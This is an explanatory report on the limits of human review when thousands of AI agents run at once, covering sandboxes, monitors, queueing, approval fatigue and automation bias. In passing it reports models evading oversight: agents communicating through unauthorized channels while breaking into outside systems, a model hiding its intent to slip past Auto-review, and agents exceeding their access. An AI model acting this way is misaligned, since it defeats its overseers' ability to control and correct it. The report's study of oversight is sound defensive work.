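# Overseeing many fast AI agents at once: the limits of human review

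## What it means to oversee many AI agents at once

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools to take steps such as running commands, editing files and sending requests over a network. An organisation can run one agent or many thousands of copies at the same time. Overseeing them means noticing harmful steps and stopping them, or at least finding out soon enough to repair the damage. Automatic checks do part of that work and people do the rest, but staff do not read any faster when their organisation goes from a hundred copies to ten thousand. With that increase, a check whose accuracy stays the same misses about a hundred times as many harmful steps.

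### Agents, actions and trajectories

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model and two kinds of software around it, a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, the harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model, and the process repeats. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services the model can use. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent, even if it gives good answers.

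Ordinary software also takes many actions a day, and nobody proposes that a person review each one. Programmers write its rules in advance, and reviewers can read and test them before it runs. An agent decides what to do while it runs, so much of what a reviewer would want to check does not exist until the agent acts. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", and adds that the effects of an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to undo.

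An agent instance is one running copy of a model that takes actions with tools. An action is a single step by which an instance affects something outside itself, such as running a command or sending a file. A trajectory is the full sequence of an instance's actions on a task, plus any reasoning it recorded.

Many safety controls for AI assistants check single actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The system blocks a forbidden action and asks the user about a sensitive one. While testing a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model and restored it after building a monitor that reviews the sequence as it unfolds. This takes more reading than checking one command, and a person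 or a system has to do it for every instance.

A model is untrusted if nobody has established that it behaves well enough to act unchecked, so an untrusted model may still be perfectly well behaved. In April, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that agents like Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, should eventually have the same permissions as employees, but that "we do not live in that future today". They added in a footnote that this future might come as soon as late 2026, though OpenAI was still adding checks in August.

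### Making a model behave well, and limiting the damage if it does not

Developers can train a model so that it rarely attempts anything harmful, which is the aim of alignment. They can also set up the model's surroundings so that a harmful attempt fails, is noticed, or does little damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and containment together as safeguards the company was strengthening, but they are different kinds of work, and one can succeed while the others fail.

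Codex is a small example of the difference. Its users can choose a mode called Full Access, in which the computer it runs on enforces no rules. OpenAI still trains the model to obey its policy, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, but in that mode the policy depends on training alone. OpenAI used both approaches to fix its long-running model. It found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, so it trained the new one to remember them better, which reduces the number of harmful attempts. For the attempts that remain, the trajectory monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

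Oversight is mostly this second kind of safeguard, and how much of it is needed depends on how well the training went.

### Two runs from September 2026

On September 5, 2026, a group of OpenAI agents completed a proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Mathematicians had been stuck on it for roughly 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group involved on the order of 10,000 agents running at the same time, and that the proof arrived about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. Some agents joined partway, when OpenAI moved them over from other problems. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agents averaged eight or nine messages a second over the 88 hours.

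OpenAI's staff steered the run, but when passing ideas between groups of agents, they used Codex to select and summarize the most useful ones, so even the summaries came from an AI system. OpenAI states that it maintained "monitoring and isolation" at all times, but it does not say how many actions the agents took or how many a person reviewed.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the other, smaller run, in which the company's Claude model searched DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 949 agent sessions, not necessarily all at once, ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 215.6 million tokens. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they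 went. They scored 3,564 candidate protein families and filed 19 reports for people to read. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) gives rounder figures of about 950 agents and 20 candidates.

A small team can read nineteen reports carefully, but it would learn mostly what the agents concluded and little about what they did along the way. That may have been enough for these two projects, because each result was checked separately. Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments on the enzyme, and Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, checked the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither check would reveal that an agent had altered something on a shared machine or read a file it should not have.

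### The layers of oversight

People cannot realistically approve every action by hand at this scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this impossible once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions, and recommends that people decide at chosen points instead, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Organisations therefore layer several checks, running the least resource-intensive first to reduce the load on the others.

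The outermost layer is a restricted environment, or sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the examples of stopping an AI system from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. A sandbox works without judging individual actions, so it uses about the same resources per action at any volume. It also blocks useful work, so organisations make exceptions to its restrictions.

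The layer behind the sandbox is a monitor, an automatic system that scores or blocks agent activity. Its recall is the share of harmful actions that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Some monitors assess an action before it happens, and others assess it afterwards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described one that reviewed sessions after they ended, so it could discover harm but not prevent it. Even a monitor with excellent recall on the activity it receives can't catch harm in activity that never reaches it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats this coverage as something for outside evaluators to test separately from the monitor's accuracy.

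Escalation passes a flagged action to a more intensive check or to a person. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an escalation process that OpenAI announced in August. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to review the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. An alert about a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

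Human review is scarce when many AI agents work at once. Oversight bandwidth is the amount of agent activity that reviewers can examine properly in a given time, and coverage is the share of all actions that a person examines. The timing of review also matters, because if an agent keeps working while a case waits for a person, other work may already depend on the action by the time a reviewer rejects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises this problem when it recommends human checkpoints only where stepping in can still change the outcome.

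The audit comes last. It is a close examination of selected past actions, whether or not a monitor flagged them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* includes samples of unflagged cases among the things that human owners need. Without these samples, an organisation can only guess at what its monitor missed.

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot that shows how much the early layers reduce the number of actions that reach a person. Of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether an action may cross the boundary. It approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the older arrangement, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

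### Ten million actions and a thousand reviews

Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent instances and each takes about 1,000 actions a day, for a total of about 10 million. If its staff can properly examine 1,000 actions a day, they review about one in every 10,000 actions.

If the proportions in OpenAI's snapshot held here, 720,000 of the 10 million actions a day would reach the sandbox boundary, the automatic reviewer would deny 7,000, and 3,000 would end with an agent waiting for a person. Going from 720,000 interruptions to 3,000 is a very good reduction, but 3,000 is still three times what the staff can handle. These figures are only a rough indication, because OpenAI notes that the ratios vary with the use and the set-up, and Codex users each answer for their own sessions.

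The number of harmful actions that get past all the checks follows from a short formula:

expected missed harms = actions × harmful share × (1 − recall)

The harmful share is the fraction of actions that do harm if nothing stops them. Recall here means the recall of all the checks together, people included. Take one harmful action in a million and a recall of 90%:

| Actions a day | Harmful actions a day | Missed a day | Average time between misses |
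|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 days |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 1 day |

Every row assumes the same model and equally good checks. An organisation that accepted one miss in 100 days, and then ran a hundred times as many agents, would have to cut its misses per action a hundredfold to keep that rate. That means raising recall from 90% to 99.9%, or using a model that does harm once in 100 million actions. Containment affects how much damage each miss does, so it does not appear in the formula.

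The harmful share of one in a million is only an illustration, but the 90% has some basis in measurement. Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and Trębacz and colleagues report 99.3% for certain attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. They also warn that a model strategically hiding its intent could make a request that looks benign, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. Recall against such a model could be much lower than either figure.

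The formula assumes that the harmful share stays constant, but it may change. Models that retain their instructions less well as a run goes on may do more harm late in the run than early. The model can also be replaced partway through. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version when one became available, and a harmful share estimated on the old version may not hold for the new one. Recall may also fall, since false alarms grow with volume and use up the reviewers' time.

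The formula also treats actions as independent, meaning that one harmful action makes another neither more nor less likely. The average number of misses doesn't depend on this assumption, provided the harmful share and the recall are right on average, but the timing of misses does. With independent actions and an average of one miss a day, about 37% of days pass without a miss and about 26% bring two or more, so misses arrive steadily enough for an organisation to learn from them. If harmful actions cluster, the same average could mean a hundred misses in one afternoon and then more than three months with none. Agents that share a model and a task have obvious ways to fail together, and they may also communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, models under evaluation communicated through unauthorized channels while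 they broke into systems outside the company.

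## How much agents produce and how much people can review

In the running example, the staff examine 1,000 of the 10 million actions a day, so coverage is 0.01%. If one person can do 50 reviews in a working day, at a little under ten minutes each, the present 1,000 reviews take 20 people. Examining every action would take 200,000 people, or 20 for each of the 10,000 agent instances, and even 1% coverage would take 2,000. Adding 1,000 instances mostly takes computing power, but reviewing 1% of their actions would take 200 more trained reviewers.

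These figures depend heavily on the assumed ten minutes. Reading speed gives a rough minimum for review time.

### How long the reading alone would take

Brysbaert (2019) estimated in *How many words do we read per minute?* that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, based on 190 studies with 18,573 participants. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that one task from a user leads to roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading that much takes about 13 minutes, or a little over a minute per action. If the agents in the running example write at the same rate, each produces about 267,000 words a day, which would take one person almost 19 hours to read. Reading the whole fleet's output would occupy about 23,000 people who did nothing else.

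The real number would be higher, because Brysbaert's estimate is for ordinary prose, while an agent's record is full of code, commands and error messages. Long and colleagues quote an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while agents write 140 to 200. Judging an action also takes longer than reading it, because the reviewer has to know what the user asked for and may need to open the file that the agent changed. Ten minutes is probably too long for an action that lists the contents of a folder and too short for one that changes a payment system. Full coverage would probably take between 23,000 and 200,000 people, which is more than any organisation will hire.

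Another study that Long and colleagues cite measured coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, compared with about 5.3 for an average reader. One person reading without a break can therefore read between a ninth and a sixth of what one agent produces while it is writing. At the usual conversion of three words to four tokens, one person reading full-time would need about 3,400 years to read the 130 billion output tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

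Research on overseeing AI has often focused on the possibility that AI systems may produce work too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. The arithmetic supports their argument because it holds even if each action is easy to understand.

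### How many agents one person can supervise

People who run several agents do not try to read everything. They let the agents work and step in when one needs help. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can control in this way fan-out. Olsen worked on the idea with two colleagues in the early 2000s, and Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, give a simple formula:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

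Activity time is how long a machine keeps making useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person spends on the machine each time. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time, so an agent that works for an hour after ten minutes of attention has a fan-out of six. A car has a fan-out of one because the driver has to steer the whole time it is moving.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having groups of eight people race to search mazes with simulated robots for prize money. Each person had 18 robots available. People kept an average of 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a way around obstacles. With the planning robots in a maze that had fewer obstacles, the average was 9.09. Making one kind of robot five times faster reduced fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, because each robot reached its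 next problem sooner.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines, because the person has to work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, thought this recall was probably the main reason fan-out would have an upper limit, however capable the robots became. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate what people achieve. How long someone leaves a robot alone depends partly on how long they think it can work unaided, which they may misjudge.

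The numbers for AI agents are similar so far. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers in June 2026, and eight of them typically ran three coding sessions at once. The researchers then built a planning tool and dashboard and tested it on 16 developers. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers completed tasks 63% faster. Their ratings of their control and their ability to redirect an agent did not improve significantly. Nine of the 16 said the tool made the output no easier or harder to verify, and one said they ended up "not thinking as hard". The sessions lasted only 20 minutes and did not require a careful code review, so the study does not measure how many mistakes people caught.

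Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a much higher ratio, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. Some of the cars may be parked, so this is not quite a fan-out. The ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars need help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions, including Waymo, disclosed this.

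Fan-out carries over to AI agents only in part. Switching between agents and dealing with faster ones clearly make oversight harder, as they do with other machines. But fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep productive, and is a poor guide to how many they can keep safe. In the mazes, a robot in trouble stopped moving, and the player could see that. An agent that copies a file it should not have touched may carry on with its task, so by this measure it needs no attention. An agent that can work alone all day has an excellent fan-out and may take 1,000 actions that nobody looks at. If the 20 reviewers in the running example divided the 10,000 agents among themselves, each reviewer would have 500 agents and just under a minute a day for each one.

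### Why cases queue even when reviewers have time to spare

Agents and monitors send cases to people at irregular times, so even a reviewer with spare capacity will have a queue. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 6 items an hour and receives an average of 5. A line forms when four items arrive within a few minutes or one item takes half an hour. At other times the reviewer sits idle, but they cannot save those minutes for the next rush. On average, each item takes one hour from arrival to decision, including 50 minutes of waiting. If arrivals rise to 5.9 an hour, the average time from arrival to decision rises to ten hours.

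The formula behind these figures is:

average time to finish = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

Let W be the average time to finish an item, μ the service rate and λ the arrival rate. The average number of items present is λW. For example, if five items arrive an hour and each stays for an hour, about five are present at any moment. A new item waits for the items already present to finish, which takes an average of 1/μ each, and then needs its own review. So W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to W = 1/(μ − λ).

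| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average items present | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 6 or more | 100% | grows without end | no stable average |

If seven items arrive each hour, the backlog grows by about one item an hour. In the running example, 3,000 cases arrive each day for staff who can handle 1,000. After 30 days the backlog is 60,000 cases, which would take 60 days to clear even if every agent stopped.

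The formula assumes one reviewer, items that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and many short reviews with a few long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that nobody withdraws an item and that the queue has had time to settle, which can take months when the reviewer is this close to the limit. The wait would be half as long if every review took exactly ten minutes, and longer if many agents hit the same obstacle and asked for help together.

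Sharing one queue among several people also helps, provided any of them can judge any case. Twenty such reviewers can handle 120 cases an hour between them, whether or not they share a queue. When 118 cases arrive each hour, the average time to finish one is about 40 minutes with a shared queue, compared with ten hours with 20 separate queues.

### Waiting, skipping and skimming

An organisation whose reviewers cannot keep up can let the work wait, skip some reviews, or have people spend less time on each. It could also hire more reviewers or run fewer agents, but then it would immediately spend more or produce less.

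Making agents wait for review preserves the quality of the check if they stop until they get an answer, but it leaves them idle. Skipping some reviews means fewer cases reach a person, which is reasonable if the organisation knows which cases are safe to skip.

Skimming is the most tempting of these. If the reviewer who receives 5.9 items an hour cuts each review from ten minutes to five, their capacity doubles to 12 an hour, and the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review drops from ten hours to about ten minutes. Everyone notices the shorter wait immediately, but harm that a hurried reviewer misses may not surface for months, if ever. Reviewers' attention can also fall for reasons unrelated to the queue, such as long runs of harmless requests.

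Most of the evidence on what organisations actually do comes from software development. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these, changes from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. When people wrote changes alone, it was core members' changes that went through faster and with less scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that accounts running automated fleets had far fewer comments per line. The number of comments is only a rough guide to attention, because a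 reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed, mid-sized software firm with several hundred engineers that sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them.

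The researchers (He and colleagues) had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. Output across the company rose more, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. The researchers cannot tell how much of the additional increase came from AI, because developers chose when to adopt it and other things changed at the same time. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, regardless of its cause.

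Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. In the queueing example, a reviewer who had been busy half the time would now be busy all the time.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
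| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume implies that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. These figures do not measure how well the automated reviewers did.

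All three responses to overload appear in this one company. Some work waited longer. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the growth in volume. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Much of the rest skipped human review, and late in the study the company began to let AI review some changes and approve them automatically. The silent approvals look like skimming, though some may have followed a careful reading. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around human reviewers, who did not get faster.

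The setting was favourable, with generous budgets and many new code repositories, and He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper bound. A company with less growth would presumably put less pressure on its reviewers.

### What a stable revert rate can hide

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly while human review decreased, and it didn't rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. If AI-written code had regularly broken the product in obvious ways, engineers would have undone more of it. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

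It is much weaker evidence about defects that nobody has found. Engineers revert a change only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix:

revert share = defective share × chance of finding the defect × chance of reverting it

The revert rate can stay the same while hidden defects increase, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 4% of changes are defective, and engineers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%, and another 2 in every 100 changes have hidden defects. If the defective share rises to 8% and engineers find only a quarter, because each of them has more code to keep track of and knows it less well, the revert rate is still 2%, but 6 in every 100 changes have hidden defects. With 3.1 times as many changes, there are more than nine times as many hidden defects in total. Nothing in the study suggests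 that this happened, but the revert rate can't rule it out.

Fast growth in the number of changes also holds the revert rate down. A defect merged in January may not surface until June, when engineers count the revert against June's much larger number of changes.

Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This check is coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no data on which files each change touched. It would also miss a fix by another developer.

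A revert rate is even less informative about what agents do outside the code. If an agent reads a private file or leaves a password on a shared machine, there may be no change to revert.

### More code than releases

In a much larger group of developers, writing more code led to only a modest increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. Lines of code rose about 17-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold, but releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose by only 30%.

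Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At zero, code and human effort would have to come in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. At any value below one, even unlimited code increases releases only up to a limit unless people also do more of the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing launches. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

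The researchers infer the human bottleneck from the pattern across stages, since the data do not directly show reviewers falling behind. Part of the gap could have a simpler cause, such as more changes in each release. Still, the result fits well with what happened at He and colleagues' company, where writing code became much faster but careful human review did not.

This kind of bottleneck is partly useful for safety, because code waiting for release has not reached its users. Most agent actions have no such waiting period. A command takes effect when the agent runs it, unless the system holds it for approval.

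## How human judgment changes under constant approval requests

Asking a person to approve a command helps only if that person would refuse a dangerous one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission many times a day. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that separates acceptable actions from dangerous ones, decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment on how well people made these decisions.

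### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

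The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

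Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so both had trouble with some of the same commands. Such shared failures are called correlated misses, and they make a second check less useful than its own recall suggests.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

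It is hard to know how well these figures apply to ordinary work. The testers had no projects at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Developers guarding their own files would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work may look like a sensible next step. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic had a product to launch. But even if having something at stake tripled the human rate, it would still be less than half the classifier's.

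Planting only one dangerous command per tester helps because anyone who notices one will start looking for another. With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. The drawback is that the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, so some of the decline may come from who was still being tested late in a session rather than from tiredness.

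Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, the 5% of harmful commands they refused late in a session was barely better than refusing prompts at random.

### What people approve and what they reject

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this fatigue, because if one action in a million were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9999% of them. The experiment is much better evidence because it shows what people do when they should refuse.

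Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every such command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Without a classifier, many of these users would realistically have had no check at all.

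Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just prefer another design. Still, they show that people will read a proposal and object to it when it concerns something they know about. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which users can compare with what they wanted. A permission prompt may show a long command in the middle of other work and leave the user to figure out its effects.

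This suggests reserving people's time for questions about goals, authority and acceptable risk. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could decide in seconds if the approval prompt asked whether to overwrite that history.

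Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That seems right, but the review needs its own time and setting, because someone who has already approved 59 requests that afternoon may approve the sixtieth out of habit.

### Attention falls during a long watch

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer that moved like a clock hand and looked for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour, for both sounds and visual signals. A telephone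 call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may see as well as before but want more evidence before they report anything, which is a shift in their criterion. In one experiment from the 1960s, people looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. Over time, correct and false reports both tended to fall while sensitivity stayed the same, so these people had mostly become more reluctant to report. Klein and Feltmate raise another possibility, that people on a long watch stop looking part of the time, which would also reduce both kinds of report.

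The comparison with watching a pointer is loose, because someone approving commands has more to do and has to respond to every request. Fatigue also can't explain most of the approvals of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, since the testers approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

### People miss what they rarely find

The rarity of dangerous commands may explain some of those early misses. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

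Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe several possible causes. People who seldom find anything may give up each search sooner, need more convincing before they accept that an item is a target, or look less towards the features a target would have. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* links rarity to vigilance, proposing that people who rarely find a target disengage from the task more often and miss targets while their minds are elsewhere.

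Harmful agent actions may be far rarer than anything in these experiments. Suppose one action in a million is harmful and a reviewer examines 50 random actions a day. On average, that reviewer would see a harmful action once every 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. They would have little chance to learn on the job what one looks like, and their daily experience would give them more reason to expect the next action to be harmless. Reviewers who see only flagged actions would see harmful ones more often, but how much more often depends on the monitor.

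### People go along with automated advice

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

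Other experiments found smaller effects, at least among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that accuracy in reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

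With figures like those for X-rays, the advice would improve average accuracy even if it were right only a third of the time. But a person who oversees an agent is there to catch its mistakes, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do the job.

People can also reach the right judgment and then act against it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee doctors who read breast images alongside misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they had picked the correct category, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI.

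An agent's request for permission is a recommendation too, since the agent has already decided the action is a good idea and may explain why. If the screen also shows that an automatic monitor considers the action safe, the reviewer must go against two recommendations to reject it. Anthropic's experiment cannot separate the effects of trust, rarity and fatigue, and some testers may not have read the prompt.

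### How developers and scientists supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched their agents run. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out plans with it, and reviewed the result. Most never went out of their way to look at the agent's reasoning. This may have been sensible because they usually gave the agent small tasks that finished quickly, but it would be less sensible for an agent that works alone all night.

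The developers relied on shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent more in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". Another still read and approved every line of serious software. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings may not hold at other workplaces.

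The shortcut about plans makes the 39% rejection rate less encouraging, because a user may examine a plan carefully and then never find out whether the agent followed it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society at a computational biology laboratory. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the scientists discovered the problem only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

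Reviewing how agents reached an answer can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at the average speed Brysbaert reports.

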